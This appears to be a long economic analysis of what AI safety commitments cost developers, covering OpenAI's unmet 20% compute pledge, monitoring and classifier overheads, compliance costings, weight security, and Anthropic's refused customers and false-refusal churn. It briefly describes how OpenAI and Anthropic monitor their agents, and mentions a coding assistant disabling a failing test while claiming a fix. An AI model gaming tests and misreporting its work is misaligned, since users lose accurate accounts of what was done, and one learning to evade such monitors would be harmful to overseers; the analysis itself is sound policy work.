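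The progress formula gives a lower cost estimate. If a ten-day lag costs Anthropic about a third as much as a 30-day delay, the company would lose roughly $160 million to $300 million of gross profit on one model. The lag applies to every later model too, so several releases a year could bring the total closer to the rent.

None of these amounts is the cost of a particular commitment. Anthropic reported the 6% as a measurement, not a quota it had to meet. Some of the work would continue without any commitment, so that part doesn't belong in C.

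### OpenAI's promise of 20%

In July 2023, OpenAI said it would dedicate "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to working out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves. It announced a team called Superalignment, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to solve the problem within that time.

In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team, that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down the team's requests for chips and that its allocation had never come close to 20%. Sutskever and Leike left that month, and OpenAI disbanded the team. Leike said publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get compute.

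Fortune's sources also said that OpenAI had never explained how to calculate the 20%. "To date" seems to base it on what OpenAI had in July 2023, but "secured" could mean only the chips already running or also those under contract. The four years could mean that the team would have a fifth of those chips throughout, or that it would receive a single allotment in instalments.

The size of OpenAI's fleet allows a cost estimate for each reading. Epoch AI estimates that the company had computing power equal to about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips at the end of 2023, 400,000 a year later and 1.7 million at the end of 2025. If the fleet grew exponentially during 2025, it averaged about 900,000 H100 equivalents, and the $16 billion that OpenAI reportedly paid for cloud compute comes to about $2 per H100-hour.

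| What "20%" means | Calculation | Price |
|---|---|---|
| One year's use of a fifth of the 2023 fleet, spread over four years | 5,000 chips for four years | $350m |
| A fifth of the 2023 fleet for all four years | 20,000 chips for four years | $1.4bn |
| The same, including chips on order, if OpenAI had already contracted for its whole end-2024 fleet | 80,000 chips for four years | $5.6bn |
| A fifth of all compute, including later growth | 20% of about $73bn, for 2024–2026 alone | $15bn |

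The highest price is more than 40 times the lowest. The last row uses the $7 billion and $16 billion already mentioned, plus the $50 billion that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified the company would spend in 2026. That row's interpretation is hard to reconcile with "to date", though a reader who remembers only "20% of its compute" would probably assume it. The third row depends on a guess about orders that OpenAI hasn't published.

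The figures in the other rows are also rough, and they are too high because the fleet was smaller in July than in December 2023. Chips were scarcer then than in 2025, so rent in the first year was probably above $2. The same computing power should become cheaper as newer chips arrive.

How tempting the breach was depends on how much OpenAI saved before it disbanded the team, about ten months after the announcement. If the team received no compute, OpenAI saved about $75 million on the first reading and about $300 million on the second. The larger amount is about 4% of OpenAI's estimated compute spending in 2024. The saving was smaller if the team did receive some chips, or if OpenAI could count safety research elsewhere in the company towards the promise. The promise could also be read as requiring little compute by that point, because a company could leave most of a four-year allotment for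 the final year. Fortune's sources mentioned a schedule of that kind as one possible interpretation.

Vague wording made the promise cheaper for OpenAI to keep, because it could always point to the least demanding reading. It also made the promise a weaker signal, since outsiders couldn't be sure what to hold the company to.

### What monitoring adds

A company can set its compute budget for safety research, but its monitoring costs rise with the amount of activity it has to watch.

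OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that its new monitoring system adds roughly 20% to the inference compute being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. Small detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to more powerful automated investigators, which read the model's reasoning and check what it did with its tools. If the system finds a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages three teams, who are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

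The system covers all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. On 7 August OpenAI extended it to every use of Astra with tools. Constantin (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that the 20% therefore applies only to certain work. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* describes the 20% as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high. Even if a cluster did only inference and OpenAI monitored all of it, the monitors would use a sixth of the cluster, because 100 units of work plus 20 units of monitoring make 120.

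If monitored inference makes up a share m of OpenAI's compute spending K, the monitoring costs

Cost = 0.2 × m × K

With K at $50 billion a year, this comes to $0.5 billion if m is 5%, $1 billion if it is 10% and $2.5 billion if it is 25%. OpenAI hasn't published m. Interruptions also cost money. A half-hour stop wastes about $200,000 on a run that uses $10 million of compute a day, and frequent false alarms could make this a significant cost.

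OpenAI told The Register that it won't pass the monitoring costs directly to customers, according to eWeek. At least at first, then, OpenAI will have to pay for the extra chips or give up other work. Much of the monitored activity is research and testing, which has no customer to bill. The company could still recover the money by raising prices across all its products, but competition would limit the increase.

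Anthropic monitors its own agents on a similar scale but hasn't published the compute cost. In August, about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on its most-used internal platform, and a monitor checked every action before an agent carried it out. Mint reports that the monitor blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion decisions, or at least 21,000 in the month. A second system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review and sent about 50 to people. At two hours each, those 50 cases would occupy only two or three employees, so nearly all of the cost must come from running the monitors and from the time agents spend waiting for them.

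### Classifiers became cheaper

A company that promises to prevent dangerous uses of its models has to check what customers ask and what the models answer. Anthropic does this with classifiers, which are smaller AI systems trained to recognise forbidden content such as instructions for making biological weapons.

Anthropic has published the compute overhead of two versions of its classifiers. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reported that the first added 23.7% to inference compute and raised the share of ordinary requests that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) described a replacement that added about 1% to inference compute and refused about 0.05% of ordinary traffic.

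Most of the saving came from checking in stages. If a cheap test costs *a* per request, and a fraction *f* of requests goes on to an expensive test that costs *b*, the average cost is *a* + *f* × *b*. To take invented figures, if the expensive test adds 25% to the cost of a request, and the cheap test adds 0.5% and sends one request in fifty to the expensive one, the total overhead is 1%. The cheap test needs little computing of its own because it reuses signals that the main model already produces while it answers.

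In the third quarter of 2026, serving customers took at most a third of Anthropic's $10 billion of compute. Running classifiers on all of this use would have cost up to about $790 million for the quarter with the 2025 version and $33 million with the 2026 version. Mistaken refusals would have put up to $65 million of revenue at risk with the first version and $8.5 million with the second. These revenue figures assume that each refusal loses its share of the company's $17 billion of revenue, which is pessimistic because the customer may rephrase the question.

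A 2025 estimate of this commitment's cost would now be too high by a factor of more than 20. Anthropic also had to pay for the research that produced the better version, but that was mostly a one-off expense, and the savings from it grow with traffic.

OpenAI's monitoring overhead may not fall as far. Its monitoring already works in stages, and the monitors have to follow an agent through a long series of actions that might each look harmless alone. One stolen password can also do more harm than one bad answer in a chat, so sending fewer cases to the expensive investigators is riskier.

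In November 2026 Dario Amodei listed Anthropic's strict filtering of biology questions among the company's costly choices, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*. thezvi agreed that these choices had come at substantial cost, but thought other considerations had forced the company to make several of them. With overheads this low, compute can't be the main expense, so if the filtering is costly, it is because biologists and their employers take their work elsewhere.

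### Safety work that improves the product

Some safety work also makes a model more useful, so its net cost is lower than the price of the chips it uses. OpenAI's alignment work, for example, includes training models to be honest about what they have done and not to exploit weaknesses in how their work is graded. Programmers have good reason to want this training too, since a coding assistant might otherwise claim to have fixed a fault when it has only disabled the test that found it.

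If an hour of safety work improves the product by an amount g, the cost of that hour is v − g, the shadow price minus the benefit. This cost will usually be between zero and v. If g were as large as v, a company that cared only about profit would do the work without any promise. The commercial benefit of safety research is therefore a reason to lower its estimated cost, but rarely to set it to zero.

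How much to subtract depends on what the developer counted as safety work. Anthropic's 6% already excludes work that serves safety and capability equally, so an analyst who reduced the figure to allow for such work would be subtracting it twice. The remaining work mainly serves safety, and its side benefits are probably modest. A developer that counted every project with some safety value could report a much larger share at the same cost.

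*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a stricter rule, under which any work that improves capabilities counts as capability research, even if it also improves safety. Its example disclosure assigns 64% of compute to capability research, 4% to other research and 4% to the classifiers that check for misuse. Other research is therefore about 6% of all R&D compute in the example. That is close to Anthropic's figure, but the example's numbers are illustrative and the two definitions differ. A stricter rule brings v − g closer to v, which makes the reported share easier to price.

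A developer that has promised a fixed share of its compute to safety research has an incentive to define safety research loosely. It could relabel work on reliability, privacy or fraud and reach its target without giving up any experiments. Dean and Larsen suggest that each disclosure describe about 30 non-capability projects, chosen at random in proportion to the compute they use, and that an outside auditor check the whole account. They think additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even if companies tried to cheat. If that means 6% of all compute, the error could exceed the share Anthropic gives to safety research, and an auditor could confirm that a company had kept a 20% promise more easily than a 5% one.

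Compute figures also leave out part of the effort that goes into safety research. Anthropic acknowledges that some of this research relies more on people than on chips, according to Business Today. A team that reads transcripts or designs tests may use almost no compute, and its cost is the researchers' salaries and the other work they would have done.

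## Bottom-up costings: testing, reporting and security promises

People do much of the work behind a safety promise. They run tests, write reports and guard computers. Regulators have a standard way to price such work, because they often have to estimate what a new law will cost the companies it covers. They list the tasks that a duty requires, multiply the hours by a wage, and add whatever the company has to buy:

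Cost = (hours × hourly wage, added up over all tasks) + compute + outside fees and equipment

The result is D (direct outlay) for new hires, or a rough estimate of W (displaced work) for existing staff.

### The EU's estimate for an ordinary AI system

In *Study to Support an Impact Assessment of Regulatory Requirements for Artificial Intelligence*, Renda, Arroyo and colleagues (2021) used this method for the European Commission's planned AI Act. They imagined an average AI system worth €170,000 and split five requirements, such as record-keeping and human oversight, into small tasks like filling in forms and holding meetings. The tasks would take 343 hours a year, which would cost €10,977 at €32 an hour. Extra staff, security testing and data brought the total to €29,277, or 17% of the system's value. Subtracting work that companies would do anyway left €18,629, or 11%.

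The percentage is easy to misuse. Fortune's *America's AI regulatory patchwork is crushing startups and helping China* (2026), a commentary critical of state laws, cites "industry estimates" that compliance adds about 17% to the cost of AI systems. That matches the 2021 ratio, although the commentary doesn't name the study. Applied to a model that cost $1 billion to develop, 17% would be $170 million, but the 2021 ratio is based on hours of paperwork and testing, which don't grow in proportion to the cost of training.

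Including a quality management system, the internal procedures a company uses to make sure it meets a standard, changed the estimated cost more than tenfold. Mueller's *AI Act Would Cost the EU Economy €31 Billion Over 5 Years* included one and put the cost for a small or medium-sized business at up to €400,000. Commission staff had left it out because they thought most companies making AI systems already had one, according to ITIF's *The Fight to Define When AI Is ‘High Risk’* (2021). CEPS (2021), the think tank where Renda and several co-authors worked, replied that a new system would cost €193,000 to €330,000 plus €71,400 a year, and that only a company without one would pay the full amount.

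### Estimates for frontier developers

*EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023), by the AI-policy non-profit The Future Society, estimated the cost of duties that more closely resemble the voluntary promises. It covered the European Parliament's draft rules for general-purpose models, the strictest version then under negotiation. The table gives its estimate for a model trained with 10^26 arithmetic operations, more than any company had used at the time.

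| Duty | Main assumptions | Cost per model |
|---|---|---|
| Internal evaluation | Five extra staff for just over five months, at San Francisco salaries of €200,000 to €425,000 a year | €644,000 |
| Outside evaluation | 30 expert-days at $3,000 each, a flat fee, and staff to help the evaluators; most models need a second round | €410,000 |
| Documentation and quality management | A flat sum based on the Commission's figures | €360,000 |
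| Total | | €1.4m |

The Future Society called these costs negligible, at 0.07% of an investment of about €2 billion. That percentage is too low because the investment includes the full purchase price of the chips, which the developer can reuse for other models. The total cost, about $1.5 million, is a more useful figure. It equals roughly 12 minutes of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026.

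The EU later agreed a code of practice for general-purpose models. *How to Comply With the EU’s AI Act* reports that the code doesn't estimate its own cost, and instead cites a German government estimate for high-risk systems of about $600,000 to start and $100,000 a year after that. In *Feedback on the Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, Brundage judged the most demanding requirements mostly feasible for big companies.

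American estimates are just as incomplete. The California Assembly Committee on Appropriations' *SB 53* (2025) analysed the state's frontier AI bill before its final amendments. It estimated that the state Justice Department would need $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year afterwards, and that planning a public computing cluster would cost the state $2.5 million. It did not estimate developers' costs.

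Governments do pass some public costs on to developers. California's *Fiscal Impact Estimate Report* (2026) estimates that a proposed commission to oversee frontier AI companies would cost tens of millions of dollars a year, mostly covered by fees, assessments and penalties. If ten companies split $30 million equally, each would pay $3 million, twice The Future Society's total for a model.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) reports several AI models' estimates of how many hours a frontier developer would need to comply with New York's RAISE Act. The estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 a year after that. At $250 an hour, about what The Future Society's best-paid evaluators earn, the first year would cost $270,000 to $700,000. Rinehart opposed the bill, and the models' estimates are guesses rather than records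 of actual work.

New York has since amended the act. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* says the changes may ease compliance for large developers that operate in several states. A company that has prepared its documents for California should therefore spend less on complying with New York's law than it did on California's.

The closest thing to a cost estimate for a promise to share information with the government comes from a proposed federal rule (Federal Register, 2024). The rule would have required quarterly reports on training plans, the protection of model weights and the results of red-team tests. *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?* (Rinehart, 2025) quotes the Commerce Department's estimate of 5,000 hours a year in total for at most 15 companies. That is about 333 hours each for 15 companies, or 1,000 each if only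 five had to report. Industry groups said the estimate was far too low.

Official estimates of this kind have a poor record. Rinehart cites a 2018 review by the GAO, Congress's auditor, which found one federal estimate too low by as much as $270 million and another too high by more than 12 million hours.

### A system card on release day

A system card is a developer's description of a new model's abilities, limits and test results. Writing one is cheap, and should cost less than the $270,000 to $700,000 estimated for a year of compliance with the whole RAISE Act as first drafted. The tests it reports cost more, but a developer would run most of them anyway to decide whether the model was ready.

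Waiting for the card could be expensive. If a fifth of gross profit depends on the newest model, as assumed for a delayed launch, one day's wait costs about $7 million for OpenAI and $17 million to $31 million for Anthropic. Even the OpenAI figure is ten times the highest estimate for writing the card.

The card delays the launch only if it is the last thing to be ready. If this happens at one launch in ten and the delay lasts three days, the expected cost per launch is about $2 million for OpenAI and $5 million to $9 million for Anthropic. But a developer that reaches launch day without a finished card has a strong reason to release the model first and publish the card later. It can avoid this problem by writing up each test as soon as the test is done.

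Laws can reduce the cost of the voluntary promise, because a developer that must already publish on release day bears only the cost of what it promises beyond the legal minimum. The version of SB 53 that the committee analysed required a transparency report by the day of deployment. New York's final act takes effect in January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), and lets developers meet its reporting requirement with a system card.

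### Outside evaluators before release

The Future Society's cost estimate for outside evaluation depends on how long the test lasts and how often the developer has to repeat it. A one-month test costs about €92,000, including the developer's own staff, and a three-month test of a cutting-edge model costs about €216,000. The study assumes that 90% of cutting-edge models fail the first time and pass the second, which raises the average cost per model to €410,000.

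These prices are partly guesswork. Academics and non-profits did most outside evaluations in 2023, so there was no normal market price, and The Future Society based its flat fee on the cost of certifying products such as cars and medical devices. The fee also excluded compute. If a developer lent evaluators 1,000 chips for a month at $2 per chip-hour, the compute alone would cost $1.4 million.

The test's timing can matter far more than its fee. The table uses the earlier assumptions for a delayed Anthropic release, including a premium that halves every three months.

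| When the outside test takes place | Delay to launch | Gross profit lost |
|---|---|---|
| Alongside the developer's own final tests | None | None |
| Afterwards, for one month | 30 days | $450m–$850m |
| Afterwards, for three months | 90 days | $1.1bn–$2.1bn |

A second three-month test would extend the delay to six months and eliminate three-quarters of the release premium. The Future Society counts the fee for the second test but not the lost time. Strictly, that further delay comes from a promise not to release a model that fails, rather than from the promise to give evaluators access.

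Developers can avoid most of the delay by giving evaluators an early version of the model, although the results may not hold for the finished one. A developer that promises "access" without a minimum period could keep that promise by giving evaluators only a few days. That would cost almost nothing, but the evaluators might not have time to find much.

### Protecting model weights

Someone who steals a model's weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a report by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues for the research institute RAND, defines five levels of protection. It identifies 38 distinct ways to attack, according to a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report.

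| Security level | Attackers the system can probably stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professionals looking for easy targets |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Leading state-level organisations in their routine operations |
| 5 | The most capable states, even when the theft is a top priority |

To price a security level, an analyst has to work out what it requires in staff, buildings, hardware and lost research time. A team of 150 security engineers would cost $150 million a year at $1 million each. A gigawatt of data centre costs about $11 billion before chips. If secure construction added 10% to that, the developer would pay another $130 million a year over 15 years, including interest at 8.5%. The team size and the 10% are made-up figures for illustration.

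Security measures also slow research. According to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, researchers sometimes still keep model weights on their own laptops, but companies will probably confine the weights increasingly to data centres. Researchers would then have to work through controlled systems and might have to wait for permission to run some experiments.

If security makes researchers 5% less productive, the formula used to price safety compute implies that research progress falls to 0.95^0.55, or about 97%, of its former rate. The last column applies the resulting lag to one Anthropic release.

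| Loss of researchers' productivity | Lag after a year | Gross profit lost on one release |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10 days | $160m–$300m |
| 10% | 21 days | $320m–$600m |
| 20% | 42 days | $600m–$1.1bn |

Nobody has published a measured slowdown for any of the five levels. But if tighter security reduces researchers' productivity by even 5%, the delay to a single release could cost more than the security team does in a year.

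For level 5, SecurityWeek quotes the RAND report's conclusion that protecting internet-connected models from the most capable attackers was "currently not feasible", and says the necessary measures could take five years. These include hardware that can keep weights encrypted while the model is running. According to *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, developers must plan some requirements, including facilities and hardware, years ahead. A developer that promised level 5 immediately could probably keep that promise only by taking its models offline, which would cost it nearly all its revenue. If it started now and set a date several years away, its main costs would be construction, staff and slower research.

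Taxpayers might cover part of the cost. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to develop the hardware, software, personnel and facility security that level 5 requires.

A promise of level 1 or 2 security probably adds almost nothing to a developer's costs. The developer would want that much protection anyway, because a thief could sell the model or hand it to a rival.

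### What the task lists leave out

Delay is the largest omission from these costings, but lost secrecy can also matter. A system card or a visiting evaluator might reveal how the developer achieved an improvement. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that some technical insights can leak through a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen, and that disclosing them could erode a company's lead.

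If a leak helps rivals catch up a week sooner, the loss can be calculated in the same way as for a week's delay, because the new model faces stronger competition for as long as it is on sale. For Anthropic, that loss is about $110 million to $220 million. Most system cards probably cost far less, since test scores reveal little about methods. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* reports that the final law also lets developers redact trade secrets.

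Legal exposure can raise or lower the estimate. A published report adds to the cost of keeping the promise because it gives plaintiffs and regulators something to use against the company, but avoiding fines reduces that cost. The version of SB 53 that the committee analysed had fines of up to $10 million. Avoiding a 10% chance of the maximum fine is worth $1 million, which would cover writing a system card but not one day's delay.

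Task-based estimates also go out of date. LawAI's *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that AI will make some compliance work cheaper. This would reduce the hours spent on documentation but not the profit lost while a finished model is held back.

The people who make these estimates often have a stake in the answer. The Future Society wanted stricter rules and found the costs negligible. The Commission was costing its own proposal. Crenshaw of the US Chamber of Commerce, which wants Congress to override state AI laws, cites a projection that Colorado's law will reduce the state's output by $7 billion and employment by 40,000 jobs. That projection measures the effect of a law about discrimination by AI systems on a whole state's economy, so it is almost no help in estimating what a frontier developer would pay to publish a test report.

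One way to check an estimate for bias is to rerun it with figures from someone who wants the opposite result. Rinehart's highest figure for the RAISE Act is 2,810 hours, and the highest contractor rate he cites is $395 an hour. Multiplying them gives a first-year cost of $1.1 million, which is less than either OpenAI or Anthropic would lose by holding back a new model for a day.

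## Refused customers: revenue lost and gained by restricting who may use a model

A developer that turns a customer away usually knows what that customer was paying, so the cost of a refusal is easier to estimate than the cost of a delayed release or a test report. Anthropic has given figures for two such decisions, one in the press and one in court. Both figures are for revenue rather than profit, and Anthropic had a reason to make each loss sound large.

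### Companies controlled from China

Anthropic's terms have long barred people in China from using Claude, but Chinese companies kept their access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere. In September 2025, Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* extended the ban to any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based where Anthropic doesn't sell. The rule took effect immediately and also covers owners in Russia, Iran and North Korea, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea*.

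Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reported that an Anthropic executive discussed the lost revenue with the Financial Times. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the loss in the hundreds of millions.

That phrase can hardly mean less than $200 million, or about 4% of Anthropic's 2025 revenue. It doesn't specify whether the loss is annual. If it is, and the gross margin was between 45% and 85% (the range for Anthropic in 2026), the company gave up at least $90 million to $170 million in gross profit a year.

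Anthropic's remaining customers spent about nine times as much in September 2026 as a year earlier. At that rate, the $200 million in lost revenue would have grown to $1.8 billion. That estimate is probably too high, because companies with Chinese owners can buy cheap Chinese models instead.

Some of the lost sales may have been worth less than their margin. One of Anthropic's stated reasons for the rule was that these companies could use Claude to train competing models through distillation. The revenue from a customer that does this has to be weighed against the business it later takes from Anthropic. Distillation continued despite the rule and was still bringing in revenue in 2026.

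The rule also had political value. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly called for technological sanctions on China, and selling to Chinese-owned companies would have undermined his case. The executive who gave the revenue figure was also announcing a sacrifice made on principle, so the figure may be high. Outsiders can't check it because Anthropic was still a private company then and its later accounts don't separate out this revenue.

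### The dispute with the Pentagon

In July 2025 Anthropic announced a two-year contract with the US Department of Defense worth up to $200 million. By February 2026 the two were arguing over its terms. The department wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic would not allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Challenge Any Supply Chain Risk Designation* (2026).

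On 27 February President Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products immediately, but gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase Claude out. The same day, the Pentagon declared the company a supply-chain risk, meaning that it considered its products a danger to national security. The Pentagon gave formal notice on 5 March, effective immediately (Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Notifies Anthropic It’s Deemed Firm a Supply-Chain Risk* (2026)).

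Anthropic sued, and its executives described the damage in court declarations. The table combines figures from AllMind's *Anthropic Claims Pentagon Feud Could Cost It Billions* with the contract ceiling and the forecast in chief financial officer Krishna Rao's declaration.

| Source of the loss | Revenue | What the figure measures |
|---|---|---|
| The contract | $200m | The most the department could have paid over two years |
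| The government-wide ban | $150m | The cut in expected annual public-sector revenue, from over $500m to about $350m |
| Fear among private customers, in named deals | $100m | A $15m deal paused, $80m of deals held up, and $5m cut from a $10m deal |
| All the government's actions, across the whole business | "Multiple billions" | Rao's forecast for 2026 |

These rows overlap. The public-sector forecast may already include the Pentagon contract, and the last row includes everything above it.

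Only $5 million of the $100 million in private deals was definitely lost. The two financial firms behind the $80 million were still willing to buy if they could cancel at any time. Anthropic could have agreed to this at little cost, since many of its customers have no long-term commitment.

Rao's forecast is at least 20 times the total for the named deals. It depends on how many companies would adopt what he called a "maximal reading" of the designation, presumably that any firm with military business had to drop Claude completely. Rao adjusted for the chance that each customer would read it that way, but Anthropic estimated those probabilities itself. It had a reason to choose high ones, because it was asking the court for an injunction, and a company generally has to show that it will suffer serious harm without one.

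The statements about the past are more reliable. According to the declarations, Anthropic's sales to date were more than $5 billion. The S-1 figures in Financial Express add up to $5.0 billion for 2023 to 2025, which is consistent with this.

Anthropic hasn't clearly won or lost in court. In June 2026, SAN's *Going public puts Anthropic’s safety mission under new pressure* reported that a judge had let the designation stand. But Anthropic had filed more than one lawsuit, and that same month Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* described the dispute as unresolved.

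### Which losses Anthropic could have expected

A company that restricts how customers use its product can expect to lose those who want to use it in prohibited ways, so Anthropic could have foreseen losing the Pentagon contract. At $100 million a year and the same margins, the contract was worth $45 million to $85 million in annual gross profit. Anthropic would lose more than that by releasing a new model a week late.

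The ban was much harder to foresee. A government that dislikes a supplier's terms normally buys from someone else. Here the government told every agency to stop using the supplier and gave it a designation that could also deter private customers. Anthropic called this unprecedented. BingX's *Anthropic annual revenue races past $19 billion* (2026) reports that a trade group, the Information Technology Industry Council, also objected to using such a designation in a procurement dispute.

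Because of the designation, private customers that had no objection to Anthropic's limits on surveillance and weapons still worried about their own government contracts.

All of these losses belong in the realised cost of the promise, because Anthropic would have avoided them by giving in. The expected cost at signing depends on how likely each one seemed. Suppose that a developer gives itself a 50% chance of losing a contract worth $100 million a year, a 5% chance of losing another $150 million of public-sector revenue, and a 1% chance of losing $2 billion from frightened customers. The probabilities are invented. The expected loss is

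0.5 × $100m + 0.05 × $150m + 0.01 × $2,000m = $78m

After February 2026, a developer would have to raise the two smaller probabilities. If they rise to 20% and 10%, the expected loss is $280 million, mostly from the frightened customers. The same promise is therefore more expensive for the next developer.

Anthropic now warns investors in its S-1 that its positions on safety could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety*).

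Once a government makes a specific threat, the developer has to decide again whether to keep its promise, now that keeping it would cost much more. Anthropic's refusal to back down is better evidence of how much it would give up to keep its limits than its original decision to write them into its terms.

### What sales did afterwards

Anthropic's run rate rose from $9 billion in late 2025 to over $19 billion on 5 March, the day of the formal notice. It reached $47 billion in May and $65 billion in July. In April, Anthropic passed OpenAI in business customers, according to Ramp's data.

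This growth makes a collapse in private demand very unlikely, but the dispute may still have cost Anthropic revenue. Its revenue for the first nine months of 2026 was about $33 billion. If it would have been $36 billion without the dispute, Rao's forecast was right, even though the published totals show strong growth.

Anthropic's shortage of computing power probably reduced the loss. When demand exceeds capacity, a developer can use the capacity one customer gives up to serve another. If a bank cancelled in the spring out of fear, Anthropic may have lost little more than the effort of signing up a replacement.

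By October, Anthropic was describing the damage more cautiously than it had in court. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) quotes a draft prospectus saying that the company "may experience material revenue losses or business disruptions" because of the ban and the designation. Companies list many remote risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, but they also risk being sued if they describe a loss they have already suffered as only a possibility. The wording therefore suggests that Anthropic hadn't identified a loss of billions by then.

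The most defensible estimate of annual revenue lost ranges from $150 million for the public sector alone to $250 million if all the named private deals also fell through. At Anthropic's 2026 margins, that is $70 million to $210 million of gross profit.

### Thirty days of stored prompts

A developer can lose customers by refusing to serve them or by setting conditions they won't accept. Anthropic did the latter in June 2026, when it began keeping prompts and responses from Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for 30 days. It argued that sophisticated misuse shows up only across many requests, so a monitor that keeps no record of earlier requests would miss it.

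The 30-day data retention requirement affected only organisations that had an agreement that Anthropic would store none of their data, or that reached Claude through the Amazon, Google or Microsoft clouds, according to *Anthropic requires 30 day data retention for Fable and Mythos*, a copy of the company's help page. These included some of the most valuable customers. Willing (2026), in *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't adopt the models because of their privacy obligations, and that Microsoft restricted its own staff's use of them.

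Metz, in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, quotes Anthropic's admission that the policy would "pose real risks to our business success (especially if competitors do not follow)". According to thezvi, the S-1 discusses the issue on page 49, and the issue was one of the reasons for the slow third quarter. Neither Anthropic nor the press has published an estimate of how many customers Anthropic lost because of the policy.

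Spending data can provide a rough estimate of the revenue lost to the retention policy. Fable's share of what businesses spent on Anthropic levelled off at about 11%, according to Ramp data in International Business Times' *Anthropic's Priciest AI Model Struggles for Adoption as Cheaper Rivals Gain Ground*. At July's run rate, that is about $20 million a day. If Fable would have earned 50% more without the policy, and 80% of that extra spending went to Anthropic's other models, then Anthropic lost about $2 million of revenue a day, or $120 million over the two months from Fable's return to sale on 1 July until the company changed course.

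Both assumptions are guesses. Analysts and investors mainly blamed Fable's high price, and if they are right, the policy cost less than estimated. But Ramp's customers may include few of the large banks and hospitals that objected most, and the policy cost more if some of those took all their business elsewhere.

Anthropic changed the policy in less than three months. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) announced a system, designed with more than 100 customers, that stores the data in the customer's own cloud account. Until the system was ready, eligible customers could use Fable with no data stored.

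An early version arrived in late November. Metz reports that the customer holds the encryption keys, while Anthropic's software scans the stored data in occasional 15-minute sessions. If the software finds something suspicious, the customer gets the details, and Anthropic gets an alert but can't read the data. Anthropic expects the storage fees to be "immaterial" compared with what customers already pay for cloud storage.

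The new system probably costs Anthropic far less in lost sales than the old policy did, though Anthropic had to pay engineers to build it. It also gives Anthropic less information, since the customer now decides what to do about a suspicious transcript. For almost 12 weeks between the two, eligible customers had neither safeguard. An estimate of the original condition's cost should therefore stop at 1 September.

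### Pricing a refusal

Safety filters sometimes block harmless requests. The earlier estimate for Anthropic's 2026 classifiers, at most $8.5 million a quarter, included only the revenue from the blocked requests.

But a customer who keeps running into refusals may leave and take all its other requests too. The price then depends on churn, the rate at which customers leave:

Loss = N × [1 − (1 − f)^n] × c × V

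- N is the number of customers.
- f is the share of harmless requests that the filter blocks.
- n is the number of requests each customer makes in a month.
- c is the chance that a customer who meets at least one mistaken refusal leaves because of it.
- V is the gross profit that the customer would have brought in afterwards.

The expression in square brackets is the chance that a customer gets at least one mistaken refusal in a month. The table shows this chance for the extra refusals reported for Anthropic's 2025 classifiers and for the rate reported in 2026.

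| Requests per month | 0.38% of requests blocked | 0.05% of requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 7% | 1% |
| 200 | 53% | 10% |
| 1,000 | 98% | 39% |

The newer filter makes just over an eighth as many mistakes, but it still interrupts two in five of the heaviest users every month. Similarly, if an AI agent's job takes 200 requests and any refusal stops it, about one job in ten fails, and the customer may lose far more than the price of one request.

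Suppose that all of Anthropic's revenue comes from customers who make 1,000 requests a month, and that customers who leave stay away for a year. At the company's third-quarter revenue rate, each month's refusals would cost about $27 million if one in a thousand customers who have a request refused leaves, and $270 million if one in a hundred does. Counting only the revenue from the blocked requests gives less than $3 million.

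Real filters don't spread refusals evenly across customers, as the formula assumes. A filter for biological weapons mostly interrupts biologists. If all the mistaken refusals fell on 1% of customers, those customers would have one request in twenty blocked and might well leave, but the other 99% would never notice the filter. Even if the whole 1% left for a year, Anthropic's one-time loss would be about $680 million, assuming they spent as much as the average customer. If a quarter left, the loss would be $170 million.

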